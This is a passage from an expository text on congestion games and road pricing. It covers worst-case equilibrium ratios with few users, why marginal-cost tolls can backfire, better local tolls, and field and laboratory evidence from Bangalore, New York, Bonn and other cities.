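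Four drivers and three towns, U, V and W, are enough to reach the ratio 5/2. Each of the one-way roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V takes as many minutes as it has cars, and each is the direct route for one driver. The roads from V and W back to U take no time. If all four drivers take their direct roads, each journey takes 1 minute and the total is 4 minutes, the lowest possible. Suppose instead that every driver goes through the third town.

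| Driver | Route | Minutes now | Minutes after switching to the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | through W | 3 | 3 |
| U to W | through V | 3 | 3 |
| V to W | through U | 2 | 2 |
| W to V | through U | 2 | 2 |

*An equilibrium with a total cost of 10 minutes, against 4 at the optimum.*

Nobody gains by switching alone, because other people's detours have filled the direct roads.

No linear network with equal users can do worse. Let f be the number of users on a road at equilibrium and g the number under the best pattern. Any user could switch to the route they take in the best pattern, and would find at most one more user on each road than there is now. Since no one gains from this, the equilibrium total E satisfies

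E ≤ Σ (c + b·(f + 1))·g

This is the inequality from the short proof of the 4/3 bound, except for the added 1, which is the user's own effect on the road. For whole numbers, g·(f + 1) is never more than (5/3)·g² + (1/3)·f². If G is the total under the best pattern, then

E ≤ (5/3)·G + (1/3)·E

so E is at most 5/2 of G. In the four-driver example, every road with a cost has g = 1 and f = 1 or 2, and in both cases the whole-number inequality is exact.

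### Why the marginal-cost toll backfires

When there are few users, the marginal-cost toll charges each user the slope of the road's cost times the number of other users on that road. In the three-driver example, this toll leaves the optimum as the only equilibrium. If all three drivers are on L, each bears 15 minutes plus a toll of 10, so one of them will move to H, where the trip costs 15 with no toll.

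On general networks, the toll can be worse than no toll. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that the toll raises the worst ratio for linear costs from 5/2 to 3. They showed this with an example of two users, whose total cost rises from 2 to 6.

These numbers come from a network in which one driver lives in town A, another lives in town B, and both work in the capital. Each town has its own road to the capital, and a separate route of two roads in a row leads from each town to the other. Every road takes as many minutes as it has cars. Total travel time is lowest, at 2 minutes, when each driver takes their own town's road. If each instead drives through the other's town and takes its road to the capital, each journey takes 3 minutes, and nobody pays a toll because no road has more than one car. A driver who switched to their own town's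 road would share it with the other driver, spending 2 minutes and paying a toll of 1. That also adds up to 3, so neither driver gains by switching, although without the toll either would save a minute.

The marginal-cost toll makes each user's cost equal to the amount they add to the total cost. A traffic pattern is therefore an equilibrium when no single user can reduce the total by switching routes. With a very large crowd and linear costs, total cost is a convex function of traffic, so a pattern that no small shift can improve is the best one. The same reasoning works for a few equal users on parallel routes. But in a network where each user takes several roads, reaching a better pattern may require two users to switch together, as in the example, where neither driver can reduce the total by moving alone.

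The toll also gives drivers the wrong incentives about detours. A driver pays nothing on otherwise empty roads, however many they take, but pays on any road they share. In the four-driver example, the toll strengthens the bad equilibrium, because the driver from U to V now bears 4 on the detour and would bear 5 on the direct road.

The problem remains when there are many users overall but each road carries only a few, as in a country with thousands of copies of the two-town network. Paccagnan and colleagues note that marginal-cost tolls do become optimal if the network stays the same while the number of users grows.

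### Better tolls for few users

Paccagnan and colleagues calculated the best tolls that depend only on a road's own cost function and compared them with tolls from earlier work that use information about the whole network.

| Toll | Linear costs | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.58 | 268 |
| Marginal-cost | 3 | 13 | 391 |
| Best fixed toll from local information | 2.155 | 5.33 | 89 |
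| Best traffic-dependent toll from local information | 2.012 | 5.10 | 55 |
| Toll from information about the whole network | 2 | 5 | 52 |

*Worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost, for equal users.*

For linear costs, local information is nearly as good as full information. A fixed toll is simple to run and gets most of the improvement. Caragiannis and others had already found the best fixed toll for linear costs, and the formula in Paccagnan and colleagues' paper gives its value as about 0.87 times the delay that one user adds to the road.

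The best traffic-dependent toll also barely changes with the number of users. On a road where each user adds one minute, the formula gives a toll of 1.01 minutes for a lone user, 1.02 each for two users and 1.06 each for three. The marginal-cost tolls are 0, 1 and 2 minutes.

These tolls discourage detours because users pay for every road they take, including empty ones. They also make sharing a road relatively less costly. Without tolls, a road shared by two users costs each of them twice as much as a road to oneself. The marginal-cost toll raises this ratio to three, while the best toll lowers it to about 1.5. In the two-town network, the best toll brings the cost of the detour to about 6 minutes and that of a shared direct road to about 3, so both drivers go back to their own roads.

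With linear costs, local tolls cannot reduce the price of anarchy below 2.012. The limiting case is a game in which each user picks one of several identical machines. A local toll must be the same function on every machine, so it leaves the bad equilibrium in place.

### The best equilibrium and the worst

A game with few users can have several equilibria, so a planner may care about the best one as well as the worst. The marginal-cost toll always makes the optimum an equilibrium, even in games where it makes the worst equilibrium worse. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2023), no other local toll guarantees that the optimum is an equilibrium.

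They also proved that the toll with the best guarantee for the worst equilibrium has no better guarantee for the best equilibrium. With linear costs, some games under this toll have no equilibrium with a total cost below 2.012 times the optimum. Charging no toll gives a better guarantee for the best equilibrium, but any local toll that improves on 2.012 for the best equilibrium must have a worst case above 2.012. Some tolls have better guarantees than no toll for both the best and the worst equilibrium.

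The choice of toll depends partly on whether the planner can influence which equilibrium users reach. In the two-town network with marginal-cost tolls, the planner only needs to tell each driver once to use their own road, since neither will then want to leave it. A planner who cannot coordinate users has more reason to choose a toll whose worst equilibrium is still good.

The worst equilibria may also be easy to disrupt. In the four-driver and two-town examples, every driver is exactly indifferent between the bad route and the good one, so a tiny subsidy on the direct roads would make drivers start switching. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that the same holds for every game that reaches the worst ratio, with or without local tolls.

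They measure how firmly users prefer their equilibrium routes by a stability margin S. To find it, add up how much each user would lose by switching alone to their route in the best pattern, and divide by the total cost at equilibrium. Without tolls, adding the margin to the proof of the 5/2 bound gives a simple limit for linear costs:

E/G ≤ 5 / (2 + 3S)

If users would lose a tenth of the total cost by switching, the ratio is at most 2.17 instead of 2.5. Hill and colleagues compute their bounds with a linear program, which also covers local tolls and sometimes gives tighter bounds than earlier ones of this kind.

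The limit falls gradually as S rises, so it does not rule out bad equilibria that users have a slight reason to stay in. With a margin of 1 per cent, the limit is still 2.46. A small subsidy might not be enough to move users out of such an equilibrium, and the planner would have to find out how large a subsidy was needed.

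## Evidence from roads and laboratories

The linear model assumes that journey times rise linearly with traffic, and that people spread out until the routes they use take equally long. Measurements on real roads and experiments with volunteers can test both assumptions.

### The engineers' formula

The main rival to the straight line is the Bureau of Public Roads formula, which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues write as

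t·(1 + α·(x/k)^β)

Here x is the traffic on a road, k is its capacity and t is the travel time when it is empty. Engineers fit α and β to the road, usually setting α to 0.15 and β to 4. A road at capacity then takes 15 per cent longer than an empty one, and a road carrying twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long. With a linear function that gives the same delay at capacity, a road carrying twice its capacity would take only 1.3 times as long.

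For each minute a user loses to congestion, they add a total of β minutes to other people's journeys. The delay a user causes therefore equals the delay they suffer when costs are linear, and is four times as large when costs rise with the fourth power of traffic.

### A straight line in Bangalore

Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, measured how travel time varies with traffic across Bangalore. He estimated the number of vehicles on the roads at each hour from about 140,000 trips that a phone app recorded for 1,774 people in 2017, and took travel times from Google Maps every 20 minutes for 30 routes. Travel time per kilometre rose linearly with the number of vehicles, from about 2.1 minutes on empty roads to about 4.2 at the busiest hour. When he let the exponent on the number of vehicles vary, the best fit was 0.82, and the data ruled out values of 1.06 or more.

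Kreindler found equally straight lines on single days and on individual main roads, which suggests that the straight line does not come from averaging over days or streets with slightly different rush hours. A citywide average could still hide roads where delay rises steeply with traffic, if drivers avoid them at busy times. The commuters he studied did use their steepest route 30 per cent less at the peak, but this lowered the slope of the routes they took by at most 14 per cent.

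The straight line doesn't quite match the linear routing game, because it relates travel time to the number of vehicles on the road at one moment, not to the number that choose the road. Slow vehicles stay on the road longer, which adds to the crowd. Let T = a + b·n be the time to drive a kilometre when n vehicles are on it. If traffic is steady and q vehicles enter each minute, then n = q·T, and

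T = a / (1 − b·q)

This curve bends upwards, and T grows without limit as q approaches 1/b. With Bangalore's figures, the congestion delay at the busiest hour is 2.1 times the delay at average density, but only about 56 per cent more vehicles enter. Over that range, delay grows roughly as the traffic entering raised to the power 1.7.

Rush-hour traffic isn't steady, so the actual effect is weaker. Kreindler calculates that one more 7-kilometre trip starting at 9 am adds a total of 14.6 minutes to everyone else's driving. The trip takes 26 minutes, about 11 of them due to congestion, so the driver causes others about 1.3 minutes of delay for each minute of delay he or she suffers. This is much closer to the linear model's 1 than to the engineers' 4.

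### Why the predicted gain is small

Kreindler used this curve to predict the effect of the best possible charges. His commuters mainly choose when to travel, not which road to take, but a departure time works much like a route. The inconvenience of leaving at that time is the fixed part of the cost, and the delay at that hour is the congestion part.

In Bangalore, charges that vary by departure time and trip length, with all the money returned, would cut the average morning trip from 37.5 minutes to 35.0. People would also travel at less convenient times, which would cancel about two-thirds of that gain. The net benefit would be 8.9 rupees a trip, or 2.3 per cent of its total cost, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 9.1 per cent. The best charges would remove 5.7 per cent of all costs above those of an empty road, compared with half in the standard model of identical commuters queueing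 at a bottleneck.

The gain is small because commuters will shift their trips by only a few minutes, and a trip at 9:00 causes nearly as much delay as one at 9:10. For the same reason, payments bring no gain in the linear routing game when the routes have equal fixed parts.

The gain depends strongly on the shape of the delay curve. If delay grew as the number of vehicles to the power 1.5, the gain would be 11.6 per cent, and with a power of 0.5 it would be 0.1 per cent. The gain also depends on how bad the peak is. If travel at the peak took 4.5 minutes per kilometre instead of 4, the gain would be 4 per cent.

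Commuters who travel at the peak would lose on balance even after the money was returned, whether the planner paid everyone the same refund or made refunds proportional to trip length. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that balanced payments harm nobody, because that result requires users who differ only in the route they take, and Kreindler's commuters want to arrive at different times.

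Bangalore may not be typical. Kreindler's estimate there is broadly similar to one for Bogotá but several times less steep than one for Yokohama. He also cites work on Beijing highways, where the cost a driver imposes on others averages about 1.6 times the driver's own travel cost. With linear costs this ratio can't exceed 1, because the driver's own cost is a fixed part plus a congestion part equal to the cost imposed on others. The Beijing curve must therefore bend upwards. An estimate of 0.66 for Rome is compatible with a straight line.

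### Steep curves in New York

If travel time rises linearly with traffic, cutting a road's traffic by a tenth can shorten the journey by at most a tenth, since the fixed part of the travel time doesn't shrink. New York made it possible to test this in January 2025, when it began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, compared speeds in New York with those in other large American cities and fitted a curve to each of six entrances to the pricing zone. In their formula, traffic moves at full speed until vehicle density reaches a threshold, above which delay grows as a power of the excess density.

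After the charge began, 3 pm speeds doubled in the Lincoln Tunnel, rose by more than half on the Williamsburg and Queensboro bridges, and didn't change on the Manhattan Bridge. The fitted curve puts the Manhattan Bridge close to its full speed at that hour, so it behaved like a route with constant costs, where removing cars doesn't shorten anyone's trip. In the Lincoln Tunnel, doubling the speed halved the travel time. If travel time rose linearly with the number of vehicles, that would require removing at least half of them.

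The fitted curves are weaker evidence than these speed changes. Cook and colleagues couldn't observe density, so they inferred it from the number of trips Google Maps recorded, assuming those trips were a constant fraction of all traffic. They also chose a formula with a threshold in advance, so a good fit doesn't show that a straight line would do worse.

Comparing gains in miles per hour can mislead as well. Cook and colleagues note that the Queensboro Bridge gained over 5 miles per hour more than the Holland Tunnel after a similar fall in density, and they attribute this to a steeper curve. But going from 10 to 15 miles per hour saves two minutes a mile, while going from 30 to 35 saves 17 seconds. The same time saving per mile therefore raises speed much more on a road that is already fast.

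*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the study, lowers the estimated rise in speeds inside the zone from 15 to 11 per cent. It attributes the effects to "steep congestion functions", in which small cuts in volume produce large gains in speed.

This conflicts less with the Bangalore evidence than it seems to, because travel time that is linear in the number of vehicles present can still rise steeply with the number entering. By the formula for steady traffic, when journeys take three times as long as on an empty road, 5 per cent fewer vehicles entering would cut travel time by 9 per cent. But a linear relationship between travel time and density can't produce the flat stretch on the Manhattan Bridge. Kreindler himself expects travel time to be far less linear on highways than on city streets.

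### What a bent curve does to the results

Replacing linear costs with a fourth power raises the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost from 4/3 to 2.15, and the right difference in tolls from half the fixed-cost gap to four-fifths of it. A power of 1.5 gives a worst ratio of 1.48 and a toll difference of three-fifths of the gap. The power of 0.82 that best fits Bangalore would give a toll difference of 4.5 minutes for a 10-minute gap, if the same power applied to the number of users choosing a route.

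A planner who doesn't know the power β will sometimes charge the wrong amount. Suppose in the running example L takes 15·(1 − x)^β minutes and H takes 10 + 15·x^β.

| True power β | No toll | Toll of 5 on L | Toll of 8 on L | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.50 | 11.67 | 11.97 | 11.67 |
| 1.5 | 11.14 | 9.71 | 9.83 | 9.67 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 6.24 | 5.29 | 5.29 |

*Average journey in minutes at demand 1.*

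With a fourth power, the equilibrium without a toll takes almost 1.9 times as long as the best split, a higher ratio than any network with linear costs can produce. The half-gap toll of 5 is too low, but it still gives 80 per cent of the possible saving. If costs are linear, a toll of 8 gives 64 per cent. In this example, a planner who is unsure of the power does much better with either toll than with none.

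### Eighteen people and two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested the equilibrium in a laboratory with linear costs. In each of 12 sessions, 18 participants, mostly students of law and economics in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With m people on the main road and s on the side road, the travel times were

main road: 6 + 2m

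side road: 12 + 3s

Participants earned 40 minus their travel time in each round. They knew that the main road was faster when both carried the same number of people, but they did not know the formulas.

At the equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road, and every trip takes 30. The best split sends one more person to the side road, which cuts total time from 540 to 539. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, taking the main road with a probability of 68 per cent, and nobody can gain by using a different probability.

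| | Average number on side road | Standard deviation | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Best split | 7 | 0 | 29.9 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 5.72 | 1.98 | 31.2 |
| Observed, own travel time shown | 5.98 | 1.78 | 30.9 |
| Observed, both travel times shown | 6.06 | 1.67 | 30.8 |

*Predicted and observed behaviour; the average trips follow from the other two columns and the cost formulas.*

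Every session's average was within 0.17 of the equilibrium of 6. The groups therefore settled clearly nearer to the equilibrium than to the best split, although the two differ by only one person.

The number of people on each road, however, kept fluctuating until the end of every session, and 4 or 5 of the 18 people changed roads in a typical round. This matches the theoretical models in which the split keeps swinging while its average stays at the equilibrium. The swings lengthened the average trip by about 0.8 to 0.9, whereas the average trip at equilibrium is only 0.06 longer than at the best split. In this game, the fluctuations therefore added about 15 times as much to the average trip as selfish choice did.

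The mixed equilibrium doesn't explain the swings either. It predicts 72 per cent more road changes than Selten and colleagues observed, and fewer people on the side road. Selten and colleagues think coordination is part of the difficulty, since any 6 of the 18 people could take the side road and they have no way to know which 6 should.

Participants also reacted to slow trips in opposite ways. About 44 per cent tended to change roads after one, while another 14 per cent tended to stay and to change after a fast trip instead, as if they expected others to crowd onto the road that had just been fast. The rest showed no strong pattern. In every session, people who changed roads more often earned less. Showing participants the travel time on both roads reduced the swings only a little.

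With only eighteen participants, each one noticeably affects the others, and playing 200 rounds in an hour and a half differs from commuting on 200 mornings. Real drivers have habits and reasons to prefer one road, which may make them switch less.

### How drivers respond to a charge

The Bonn experiment had no tolls, but Kreindler's study includes a field experiment that did, with 497 Bangalore commuters. For some of them, he drew a circle on their usual route and charged a flat fee for driving through it, leaving a slower detour free. He deducted the fees from an account he had filled in advance. To stop people from hiding trips, he also charged them on days when they didn't travel.

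Before the charges, commuters took a detour on 8 to 12 per cent of their trips. In the first week, the rate was 40 per cent among those being charged and 12 per cent among those who would be charged later. When the second group was charged in the fourth week, it took the detour on about 35 per cent of its trips.

So people trade minutes for money when choosing a route, as the model assumes. But the first group still took the detour about 20 per cent of the time for at least three weeks after their charges ended, whereas in the model a toll's effect ends with the toll. People who already knew the detour also kept taking it, so Kreindler attributes the persistence to a cost of changing routes, which he estimates at 82 rupees, the value of about 8 minutes of driving.

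The experiment also shows how hard it is to estimate the money value of travel time, which the planner needs to set any toll. Kreindler's main estimate is 595 rupees an hour, over three and a half times the average wage in the sample. A toll worth 5 minutes would then be about 50 rupees, with a margin of error from 21 to 83 rupees. But in a phone survey, about half of the charged participants couldn't remember features of their own charges. If half of the charged participants ignored the charges, the estimate falls to 29 rupees an hour, and the toll to about 2 rupees.

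Participants also overestimated how much longer the detour would take, putting it at 13.6 minutes on average when the Google Maps average was 6.5. A planner who sets a toll from measured travel times may therefore divert fewer drivers than expected.

These commuters were too few to change the traffic, so the experiment shows how individuals respond but not what equilibrium a city's traffic would reach. In the two-route game, every user who leaves the tolled route slows traffic on the other route. But in New York, where the toll applied to everybody, Cook and colleagues found that speeds also rose outside the toll zone, by about 4 per cent even on roads where fewer than a fifth of cars had been heading into it. Many drivers probably stopped making the trip by car, which a model with a fixed number of users leaves out.

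The Bronx may be an exception, because average speeds there fell by 2.5 per cent. Cook and colleagues found no significant slowdown on any one type of road in the borough, and suggest that the average fell partly because some driving shifted from highways to slower streets.

### Measured losses in whole cities

Researchers have to calculate the best split of a real city's traffic from a model of the roads and their cost curves, because they cannot observe it. Errors in the curves carry over into the estimated loss.

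*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* summarises several studies. Youn and colleagues (2008, 2009) found that in Boston, London and New York the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost is 1 in light traffic, rises and falls in moderate traffic, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. The running example has a simple version of this pattern. O'Hare and colleagues (2016) linked these changes in the ratio to routes coming into and going out of use, as the theory for linear costs suggests.

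Monnot and colleagues (2017) studied the actual commutes of many students in Singapore and concluded that the ratio was low overall and far from the worst case. Students are only part of a city's traffic, though, and travel mostly at school hours, so their journeys are better evidence of how well people choose routes than of how much time the whole city loses.

Kreindler's figures imply a similarly low ratio for the timing of trips in Bangalore. Counting inconvenience as well as time, the average trip costs 390 rupees at equilibrium and 381 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.02. If delay grew with the number of vehicles raised to the power 1.5, the ratio would be about 1.13. The model of the San Francisco Bay Area described earlier, which used fourth-power curves, gave a ratio of 1.04 for the choice of routes.

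A city can be heavily congested even when its ratio is near 1. Kreindler cites a ranking of Bangalore as the most congested city in India. In his model, congestion accounts for 14.4 minutes of the average 37.5-minute trip there, and the best possible charges would remove only 2.4 of those minutes.
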